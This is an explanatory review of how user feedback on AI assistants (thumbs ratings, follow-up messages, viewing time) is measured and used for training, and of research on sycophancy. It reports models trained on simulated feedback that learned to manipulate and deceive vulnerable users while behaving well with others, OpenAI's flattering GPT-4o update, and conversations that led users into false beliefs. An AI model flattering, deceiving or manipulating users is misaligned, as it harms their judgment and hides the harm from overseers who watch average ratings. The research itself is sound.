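Google's internal code editor includes an assistant with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for every answer. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 of the company's developers for nine weeks in spring 2025. The developers sent the assistant about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 answers, or 0.6%. The sample excluded anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, so people briefly trying out the tool can't explain the low rate. Nam and colleagues think developers had little reason to interrupt their work to rate answers.

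To get more out of the log, the researchers used a language model to label the tone of each message as a reaction to the answer before it. This is possible for about 83% of messages, all except the first in each conversation. Most messages just give the next instruction, so about 75% of all messages were neutral, while 7% were negative and 1% positive. Tone therefore provided a usable signal for about 8% of messages, thirteen times as many as the thumbs did. When two of the researchers labeled a sample by hand, their labels matched the model's 75% of the time. Only 32 messages had both a clear tone and a thumb. The two tended to agree, but there were too few cases to show how closely.

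How common feedback seems depends on whether one counts messages, conversations or users. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a public chatbot whose users rated about 5% of its messages, but 19% of conversations contained at least one rating, and 31% of users gave at least one. Crowdworkers later judged liked messages good more often than other messages, and disliked messages good much less often. The likes and dislikes therefore contained information about quality that strangers could recognize, which is different from information about one user's taste.

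People report rating answers more often than these logs suggest. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users about how often they used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Of the about 400 people who answered, 29% said they did so most times or every time they used ChatGPT. People who answer a survey about feedback may be unusually willing to give it. About a third of those who explained why they had never rated an answer hadn't known they could.

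The largest body of ratings described in detail comes from Claude, Anthropic's assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The monthly thumbs-up share fell from 75.7% to 72.8% by December 2024, then rose to 83.7% by July 2025 and was 83.6% in November. The researchers drew almost the same number of ratings from every full month, so the sample doesn't show whether rating became more common.

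Over the same period, software development remained the largest category of conversations, but its share fell, while the shares of conversations about mental health and personal relationships rose. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models improve, users may have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other conversations make up more of the ratings. They also warn that users choose whether to rate, and may do so mainly when an answer is notably good or bad. They therefore advise against comparing rates in this data with rates in general use.

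The warning matters because so many answers go unrated. If users rate 0.6% of answers and approve of 80% of those, the share of all answers they would approve of could be anywhere from 0.5% to 99.9%. Both extremes seem unlikely, but ruling them out requires an assumption about what users thought of the answers they didn't rate.

Most reactions can look good by one signal and bad by another. Among Google's developers, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. A large study of ChatGPT messages, quoted in National Review, also used a classifier to look for satisfaction in users' next messages. It found about three good interactions for every bad one in late 2024 and more than four by July 2025. The classifiers used different criteria and the tasks differed, so these results don't show that ChatGPT was better than Google's assistant. Among ChatGPT users, the ratio of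 good to bad interactions was below three to one for those who wanted technical help and above seven to one for those who were expressing themselves.

The same study found that requests for information or advice did better than requests to produce something, both in the classifier's scores and in users' direct feedback. Because the two signals agree, the difference is less likely to come from which users choose to give feedback. It may still not reflect how good the answers were, since users can soon tell whether a program runs but may never learn whether advice was right.

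### What people think a thumb is for

A thumbs-down could refer to a sentence, a whole answer or the product. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, asked 13 eBay buyers and sellers to imagine a problem with one of the site's AI features and show how they would report it. Participants readily chose the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. But when the problem seemed harmful or technical, some skipped the thumbs and searched the menus, because they saw the thumbs as a way to vote, not to give details.

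Participants also disagreed about what they were rating. Even when the screen showed a single generated item, some thought the thumbs referred to that item and others to the feature as a whole. Interpretations varied even more when a response combined text with recommended products. The study had 13 participants and used imagined problems, so it can't show how common each interpretation is, but it shows that a log can contain identical thumbs ratings from people who were judging different things.

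Frik and colleagues also inspected 40 products with AI features, of which 32 asked for feedback. These products almost always invited complaints but less often invited praise. Some asked for both on the web but only for complaints on a phone. If users of such a product moved from computers to phones, its ratings would get worse even if the answers and the users' opinions stayed the same.

Other buttons are just as ambiguous. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a tool that comments on research papers and lets users vote on each comment or mark it as resolved. Users voted on only 2.5% of 27,587 comments. They marked 24% of upvoted comments as resolved, but 41% of downvoted ones, probably because many users clicked the button to dismiss comments they disagreed with. Counting every resolved comment as a success would therefore reward some comments that users had downvoted.

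A written complaint doesn't necessarily come from an unhappy user either. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) analyzed two surveys in which positive comments were a good sign of overall satisfaction, but many people who gave high ratings also left negative comments, perhaps because they hoped someone would fix a problem. So a complaint can be better evidence of what to repair than of whether the user wants the product.

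### Viewing time and rephrased requests

Search engines have long used behavior to estimate satisfaction. If someone clicks a result and stays on the page for more than 30 seconds, engineers usually assume the page was useful. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* why this rule fails for the AI summaries that now appear above search results. A long visit to a page below the summary may mean that the summary left out what the user needed, or that it was so interesting that the user wanted to read more.

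Wang and colleagues tested such rules on 1,318 searches from a commercial search engine, whose users had rated the summaries from 1 to 5. Predictions based on viewing time had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together. Predictions based on clicks and rephrased searches reached 0.18. The researchers also trained a language model on 5,271 other searches to read the search, the summary and the pages the user saw, and to decide whether each action was a good sign, a bad sign or neither. Its predictions reached 0.46 on the same 1,318 searches.

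The improvement supports their argument that an action's meaning depends on its context. But a correlation of 0.46 means the predictions account for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings, and on average they were off by more than a point on the five-point scale. Even with full context, behavior is a rough guide to what the same person would say if asked.

Engineers usually treat a rephrased request as a complaint, and research on search engines has found that a similar query soon after the first tends to indicate dissatisfaction. A rephrased request to an assistant is harder to interpret. Someone who reads a draft essay and asks for "something more restrained" may have received a poor draft, may have worked out what they wanted by reading it, or may have forgotten to mention a requirement. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and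 Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The user could have said this even if the first recipe was excellent.

A language model was used to separate such cases from real faults by judging whether each piece of critical feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It judged that only 47.9% should, and a person who checked 165 of its judgments agreed with 86% of them. An engineer improving an assistant for everybody might reasonably discard the rest. But the discarded feedback is more useful for learning what a particular user wants, because a request for a vegan recipe gives information about the user and a correction of a wrong cooking time doesn't.

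### Training on what users say next

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether such reactions could improve a model. They used two public collections of conversations: WildChat, mainly from people doing everyday tasks with a free chatbot, and LMSYS, mainly from people comparing models on a testing site. They counted criticism, rephrasing, corrections and requests for clarification as negative feedback. By this broad definition, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

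Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were of higher quality than average, perhaps because users were pleased to get good answers to hard questions. In LMSYS, they were of lower quality than average, and many came from users who were trying to get around the model's safety rules and praised it when it complied. Feedback was also hard to detect automatically. In fully annotated conversations, a language model found 36% of the feedback that people had marked, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback.

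Liu and colleagues then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. One method made answers that users had praised more likely and answers they had criticized less likely. The others trained the models to imitate new answers by a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. It answered either random requests or requests that had drawn complaints, and in one version it also saw the complaint. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, and WildBench, a set of longer requests from real users. For WildChat, the scores were:

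| Training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Favor praised answers over criticized ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

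Training with the complaints produced the best scores on the short questions. On the longer requests, it did worse than training that ignored the complaints, and for Vicuna it did worse than no further training. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow the instructions less closely. The vegan example fits this explanation, since a model that learns from one user's unstated wish may impose it on the next user. Training on random requests worked about as well as training on those that drew complaints, which suggests that most of the benefit came from imitating a stronger model.

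Don-Yehiya and colleagues object that AI judges like the one in this experiment often fail to detect when feedback has helped. They had models revise flawed answers from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. A larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and a smaller one in 53% with it and 26% without. But an AI judge comparing the two revisions usually preferred the one written without the complaint. When only the revision written with the complaint fixed the problem, the judge chose it in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

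Their evidence is strongest for answers where they had deliberately inserted an error. The larger model's success rate on these rose from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%, and human checks largely confirmed which revisions had worked. For the real conversations, human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts. The experiments also tested whether a complaint helps repair the answer it is about, not whether training on complaints improves later answers to other people. The results therefore weaken the case that feedback is useless, but they don't overturn Liu and colleagues' mixed results.

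Training on users' reactions can reinforce failures, even when the reactions are interpreted correctly, if users don't know whether the assistant succeeded. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, trained small models every night on the day's attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. In a customer service test, the simulated customer could see the conversation but not whether the assistant had completed the task. The program interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. The customers wanted their tasks done and thanked the assistant because they wrongly believed it had done them.

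In a separate shopping test, the simulated users knew the outcome but sometimes politely thanked the assistant for trying when it had failed. One version of the program counted these thanks as approval, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed. Across 97 two-week runs of the shopping test, models ended up doing worse when failures made up a larger share of their lessons. Real users may be less polite than simulated ones, and larger models may be more robust, so the exact figures are unlikely to hold outside these tests.

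In 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to its GPT-4o model had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. Frik and colleagues recount that OpenAI identified several causes, including an additional reward signal based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Because there were several causes, we can't tell how much the ratings contributed, but the episode shows that a company can train a model on real approval and get a product it then considers worse.

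### Why an average rating can move

Claude's share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 76% to 84% in a year. The answers may have improved, or users' tastes or beliefs may have changed. The share can also rise because different people are rating, because people are using the assistant for different tasks, or because they have changed their standard for what deserves a thumbs-up.

Take an assistant whose users are half programmers and half people seeking personal advice, all year round. Programmers who rate answers approve of 70% of them, and advice seekers who rate approve of 90%. During the year, many programmers who used to rate answers leave, and programmers who never rate replace them. Among advice seekers, the opposite happens. (All of the numbers are invented.)

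| | Programmers' ratings | Advice seekers' ratings | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 900, of which 70% positive | 300, of which 90% positive | 900 of 1,200, or 75% |
| November | 400, of which 70% positive | 800, of which 90% positive | 1,000 of 1,200, or 83% |
| November, if both groups had become less satisfied | 400, of which 67% positive | 800, of which 87% positive | 964 of 1,200, or 80% |

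Between January and November, overall approval rises by 8 points although nobody has changed their mind. In the last row, it rises by 5 points although it has fallen by 3 points in both groups. An engineer who saw only the overall figure would conclude that users had become happier.

A common remedy is to reweight the ratings so that the mix of raters matches the mix of users, as *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* recommends for surveys. With programmers and advice seekers weighted equally, approval is 80% in both months if satisfaction hasn't changed, and 77% in November if it has fallen. But reweighting corrects only for differences the company has recorded. It also assumes that, within each group, the people who rate are like those who don't. If programmers press the button mainly when they are annoyed, the weighted figure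 will still be too low.

Changes in tasks can have the same effect even when the same people are rating. In the ChatGPT study, there were about 2.7 good interactions for every bad one in technical help, and more than 7 for every bad one in self-expression. Someone who used an assistant to fix spreadsheets in January and to write a diary in April would probably seem more satisfied in April, even if their tastes hadn't changed and the assistant hadn't improved at either task.

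The remedy is to compare ratings within one kind of task. Sharma and colleagues did this for another trend in the Claude data, a rise in conversations that might undermine users' own judgment. These conversations became more common both overall and within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the rise. The check doesn't rule out a change in who was rating, and they say they can't attribute the rise to any single cause.

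Changed standards are harder to detect. A thumbs-up means that an answer was good enough for the user, and that standard can change. Suppose a user values answers on a scale from 0 to 10 and at first gives a thumbs-up to anything worth at least 7. After a year of better answers, they require at least 8. An answer worth 7.5 would have earned a thumbs-up in January but not in December, even though the user values it just as much and is just as confident that it is right. The assistant's typical answer could improve from 7.2 to 7.8 over the year while this user gave far fewer thumbs-ups.

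Standards can also shift because the company changes the question, as Netflix may have done when it relabeled its stars. Users may click a button labeled "Helpful" more often than one labeled "Excellent" for the same answers.

A company could check whether users' standards have changed by asking the same users to rate and compare the same answers in January and again in December. If users approve of fewer answers in December but still choose the same one in each pair, their standards have probably risen. If their choices have changed too, higher standards alone don't explain the difference, and the company would have to find out whether users had learned something about the answers or had come to like a different kind.

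## Whether assistants change what their users believe and like

An assistant sometimes teaches its users something new or leads them to like a different kind of answer. Part of the log then reflects that influence, and training on the log rewards the assistant for influencing users in the same way again.

### How an answer can raise its own rating

An answer can win a better rating just by changing what the user believes about it. Suppose someone asks whether they were right to cut off a friend. Good advice is worth 10 to them and bad advice 0, and they give a thumbs-up to anything they think is worth at least 7. (The numbers are invented.)

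| Answer | Real chance that the advice is good | Chance the user gives it after reading | Real value on average | Value in the user's eyes | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 80% | 60% | 8 | 6 | no |
| Flattering | 40% | 90% | 4 | 9 | yes |

The user wants good advice in both rows, so their tastes are the same. They are just more likely to believe they got it when the answer is flattering.

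Carroll and colleagues showed in theory that training on approval can reward an assistant for changing its users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) gave early evidence from simulations that this could happen in practice. Language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify those users and behaved well with everyone else. An engineer watching average ratings could easily miss this, because the other 98% would get normal answers.

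Companies have since trained on real reactions. Meta built a model that predicts Love reactions. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the rates it predicted for ten past updates had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates among live users. But Meta's team warned that, used alone, the model would mostly reward a positive tone, so it had to be combined with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

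On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Each change in the update, including a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

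OpenAI released the update after automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It began restoring the previous version on April 28. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

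Thumbs ratings were part of both the training and the trial with users, so the trial was unlikely to reveal a fault that user approval had helped to cause. The episode shows only that the model changed. OpenAI did not report whether users' beliefs or tastes changed in the few days before the rollback.

### Approval of conversations that may mislead

Better evidence about users comes from *Who's in Charge?*, the study whose rated Claude conversations appeared in the previous section. Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They had a language model look for three ways in which a conversation could lead a user astray:

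- The user could form false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that strangers are spying on them.
- The user could adopt value judgments that aren't their own, for example by letting Claude decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- The user could act against their own values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude wrote word for word.

The researchers call these potentials for distortion, because one conversation rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do. The most common severe kind was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

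In the sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, about 80% of ratings were positive. Sharma and colleagues compared that baseline with users' ratings of two groups of conversations: those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion, and those with signs that distortion had happened.

| Kind of distortion | Approval where it could happen | Approval where there were signs that it had |
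|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | above baseline | above baseline |
| Value judgments | above baseline | well below baseline |
| Actions | above baseline | well below baseline |

The split in the last column makes sense if people rate a conversation by what they believe at the time, since someone who has adopted a false belief doesn't know it is false. In one group of about 50 conversations, users thanked Claude for opening their eyes to conspiracies, and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. In a similar group, users had sent romantic interests or relatives messages Claude had drafted. Many regretted it at once, so they could say that something had gone wrong. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition."

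However, the researchers' method produces part of this split. They often identified a distorted action or value judgment by the user's expressed regret, and people who express regret are likely to press thumbs-down. They would not have counted someone who regretted a message but never told Claude. So the low approval in the table shows that ratings can reflect a bad result when the user notices it and returns to the conversation, but not that users generally dislike being led into actions that don't suit them.

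Sharma and colleagues list other limits. Each rating covers a whole conversation, users choose whether to rate, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The above-baseline approval held within every subject area, so it isn't just because people rate personal conversations more generously. But users in the conversations with a potential for false beliefs were often looking for validation from the start, so their approval may partly reflect getting it, whether or not Claude changed their minds.

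None of the three categories measures a lasting change in taste. One is false beliefs, which are beliefs in the sense used here. The other two concern whether the user's judgments and actions still match their own values, which are assumed to stay the same.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model would pass users' approval on to an assistant. They wrote 360 conversations designed to tempt an assistant into misleading the user or taking over from them, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. A preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers picked the best of several. Its picks show more about what it rewards when it has more answers to choose from. For example, if half of the answers misled or took over from the user, a preference model that always avoided such answers would pick one from a set of four only when all four were like that, or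 one time in 16.

With the real preference model, choosing from more answers did not much change how common bad ones were. This is better than the thumbs data would suggest, since users approved of such conversations more than average. But training with this preference model wouldn't remove the behavior. The prompts were also artificial, and the classifier was unreliable. It sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added something like "but you know best."

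### How agreement changes beliefs

An experiment can show whether an assistant caused a belief, which observing real conversations can't. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which a Reddit community had judged their side to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other.

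After the live conversation, people who had talked with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right. They were also about half a point (10%) less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Across the three experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the chatbot.

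How sure people are that they were in the right is a belief. Their willingness to apologize depends both on how likely they think it is that they were wrong, which is a belief, and on how much they value the relationship, which is a taste. The change in belief is enough to explain the drop in willingness to apologize, because someone who cares about a friend as much as before will still be less inclined to apologize once they think the friend was at fault. The experiments therefore give good evidence that agreement changes beliefs, but no evidence that it changes tastes.

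They also had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. It compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in a study of 1,099 people discussing conflicts. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, and were no worse at seeing that person's side. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the effect of flattery alone may be smaller than 1 point.

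An assistant can distort beliefs without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule, which was that numbers had to be even. If someone guesses that the rule is multiples of four, an assistant that offers 8, 12 and 20 gives true evidence that fits the guess, but a random even number such as 6 would expose the mistake. Among people who saw random examples, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the share among those who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses.

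### When people allow for flattery

The experiment that covered the widest range of decisions suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in a fund or how much money to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary one, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their initial leaning.

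The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the arguments it raised favored the user's leaning. Even so, users who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to it. The gap between the two groups was about 1.03 standard deviations without a chatbot and 0.22 smaller with the ordinary one. If users had taken the chatbot's arguments at face value, the gap should have grown. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

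The more sycophantic chatbot, whose arguments were 77% favorable, left the gap about as large as it was without any chatbot. So flattery had an effect, but the ordinary chatbot's useful information outweighed it. People who used the ordinary chatbot were also more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, which Bayes' rule could explain. Suppose a user thinks they are 50% likely to have been right in a quarrel. An honest adviser would agree with them 80% of the time if they were right and 20% of the time if they were wrong, so one agreement from an adviser known to be honest should raise their confidence to 80%. A flatterer always agrees, so a flatterer's agreement should not change their confidence. If the user thinks the assistant is equally likely to be honest or a flatterer, one agreement raises their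 confidence to 60%. After ten independent agreements, their confidence falls to about 53%, because an honest adviser would seldom agree so consistently.

Regular users have had more chances to learn this, and in the experiment the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly. But an assistant that flatters only some of the time is harder to detect. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates perfectly rational users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic and try to work out how often. They spiral into false beliefs much less often than users who suspect nothing, but still more often than they would without sycophancy.

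The experiments also covered different kinds of question. People may badly want to be right in a quarrel, but most have little pride invested in how many hours to spend training an imaginary horse, one of the 30 decisions. Conversations in the decision experiment also lasted only about three minutes. Its results are good evidence that a sycophantic assistant doesn't always push people further in the direction they were leaning. They are weaker evidence about personal disputes, and provide little evidence about the long conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found users building up elaborate false beliefs.

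### Liking it less and wanting it more

Tastes probably take longer to change than beliefs, so testing whether an assistant changes them requires repeated use. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of one model by directly adjusting its internal activity. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and showed an interest in the user. The coldest were formal and avoided any sign of a relationship. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

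| Outcome, mostly on 0–100 scales | Kind of outcome | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | taste | 7.4 points higher on average, but the lead fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth |
| How helpful it was | judgment of usefulness | no significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | attachment | 6.0 points higher, and the lead grew |
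| Wish for AI companionship in future | mainly taste | 5.8 points higher |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | belief | 4.9 points higher |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | both | 14.5 points higher |

Over the weeks, people liked the warm versions less but grew more attached to them. Kirk and colleagues compare this to psychologists' distinction between liking something and wanting it. They estimate that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and that this happened to one additional person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

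A company that trained on first-day ratings would overestimate how engaging users find warmth in the long run. Return visits could also mislead it. Agarwal and colleagues' proposed method treats lasting effects on visits as a sign of usefulness, but here people wanted more of something they didn't find more useful.

The wish for future companionship is the closest these experiments come to showing that an assistant changed a taste. People who had a single conversation showed no such effect a month later, so it seems to require repeated use. But the people who showed this effect also became more likely to believe that AI is conscious. Someone who thinks an AI may have feelings could value its company more, even if what they want from a companion hasn't changed. An information experiment can't separate a change in taste from a change in belief here, because nobody has a verified answer to whether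 AI is conscious.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial in which 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot or had no chatbot. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one became more inclined to take personal problems to it, relative to friends and family. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. One explanation is that effortless agreement raised the standard by which they judged their friends. If so, they may want the same things from a friend as before but rate their friends lower, just as a user can give fewer thumbs-ups after a year of better answers.

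### Assistants that remember their users

Most of these experiments fixed how agreeable the assistant was, but a real assistant may become more agreeable as it learns about a user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people, about 90 requests per person. They compared five models' answers with and without this history.

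*Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe's MIT account of the study, reports that conversation history made four of the five models more likely to agree with users who asked for personal advice. A short user profile stored in the model's memory had the largest effect. Some models also agreed more when the researchers added made-up conversations that contained nothing about the user, so the length of the text may itself matter. Models reflected users' political views more only when they could infer those views from the conversation, and users said the inferences were correct about half the time.

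In a feedback log, a change in the assistant could easily look like a change in the user. Suppose someone's approval rises from 70% to 80% over their first three months. They may have come to like the assistant's style, or the assistant may have started agreeing with them more as it remembered more about them. An engineer could find out by turning memory off for a random group of users and comparing their ratings with those of users who still have it on.

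Memory may not raise approval, though. In the four-week British trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some models access to earlier conversations. Users noticed, but they didn't find those models more engaging, likeable or helpful. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a general effect.

### Whether users knowingly want agreement or warmth

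Alternatively, users may know that an assistant is flattering them or making decisions for them, and like it anyway. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high approval they found might reflect a lasting wish to defer. Deferring isn't necessarily a mistake, as patients routinely defer to doctors. If users knowingly choose to defer, their approval is good evidence of what they want.

Some users want warmth and know what they are choosing. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that users called the new model cold and robotic, and that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% expressed some form of attachment, such as companionship. Other users complained that they had built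 their work around the old model. Many had tried both models, so their preference was better informed than a thumbs-up for one answer. But people who join a campaign aren't typical users, and wanting a warm assistant is different from wanting one that agrees with you when you are wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues studied a less unusual group. They had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose one to continue with. People chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. They seem to have enjoyed feeling understood, which supports the idea that they wanted warmth. But nobody told them the chatbot was designed to agree with them, so their choice doesn't show that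 they would knowingly accept flattery.

Other evidence suggests that many people don't notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), participants worked on problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, and 12 of the 24 said they noticed no differences. One participant rejected a correct explanation from the less sycophantic chatbot and then rated that chatbot unreliable because they still believed their own mistaken theory. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective," "fair" or "honest." This suggests that they wanted an honest opinion and thought they had received one.

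More sycophantic chatbots did not get significantly better ratings in two experiments, although they should have if people wanted agreement for its own sake. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had nearly 400 people use one of four versions of a recent model to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. Users rated neither of the two deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

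However, people rated a version instructed to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, this version remained accurate 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Users may dislike disagreement, or they may have disliked how this version expressed it. The participants couldn't tell that it was more accurate, so they weren't deliberately giving up accuracy for pleasant conversation.

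A company could test that directly with an information experiment. It would show some users these accuracy figures before they choose an assistant, and include one that is both warm and accurate among the options. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this combination is worth trying. When they varied warmth and agreement separately, a friendlier tone did not significantly change whether people thought they were in the right. Users who switched to an accurate assistant after seeing the figures would have been mistaken about what they were getting before. Those who still chose the sycophantic assistant over both accurate ones would have shown that they want agreement even when they know it comes with lower accuracy. The company would still need to test new users as well as experienced ones, because people who have spent months with an agreeable assistant may want agreement partly as a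 result.

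## Whether users' ratings hold up over time and after consequences

A thumbs-up records what one person thought at one moment, and an entry like Meta's holds only one such reaction. Learning whether the opinion lasts requires asking the same person again. Researchers who did this found that ratings can change considerably within weeks, and sometimes within two days, but it is much harder to tell from their data why.

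### How often preferences move in two weeks

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people through seven surveys over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants rated the same 52 everyday preferences, on matters such as spicy food, crowds and competition, using a seven-point scale. They also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, then listed and rated six preferences it might affect. In the next survey, they said whether the experience had happened and rated those six preferences again. The study produced 83,024 ratings.

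Li and colleagues count an event as having changed someone's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences, and the ratings that moved did so by 3.6 points on average. The figure depends heavily on the cutoff:

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events with two to five such moves | Average number of ratings that moved |
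|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% | 3.9 |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 3.0 |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 2.6 |
| 4 points | 6.6% | 2.6 |

So some movement followed most events, while large movement followed few. Li and colleagues chose the three-point cutoff to capture large changes.

The bigger problem is that people's ratings vary even when nothing has happened to the person, as with the annotator who scored the same greetings 10, 50 and 100. Suppose that none of the 470 events had any effect and each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points or more through carelessness or mood. If the moves were independent, about 18% of events would still meet the definition. A rate of 13% seems high for people who are paying attention, but Li and colleagues don't report the actual rate.

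People whose plans were cancelled would provide a useful comparison, because they also rated six linked preferences twice, two weeks apart. If the same pattern followed 12% of cancelled events, for instance, the events themselves might explain only 5 or 6 of the 17.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues left cancelled and delayed events out of their main estimate and report no comparison with them, though anyone could make one with the released data. The control would be imperfect, because a cancelled trip can make someone less keen on travel, and people who cancel plans may differ from people who keep them.

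The sample was also unusual. Of the 160 people, 139 worked in data annotation or AI training, 128 were single, and all but one were between 18 and 39. People who rate things for a living may rate more consistently than most people, or be more willing to use the ends of a scale. The 17.5% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user's preferences change.

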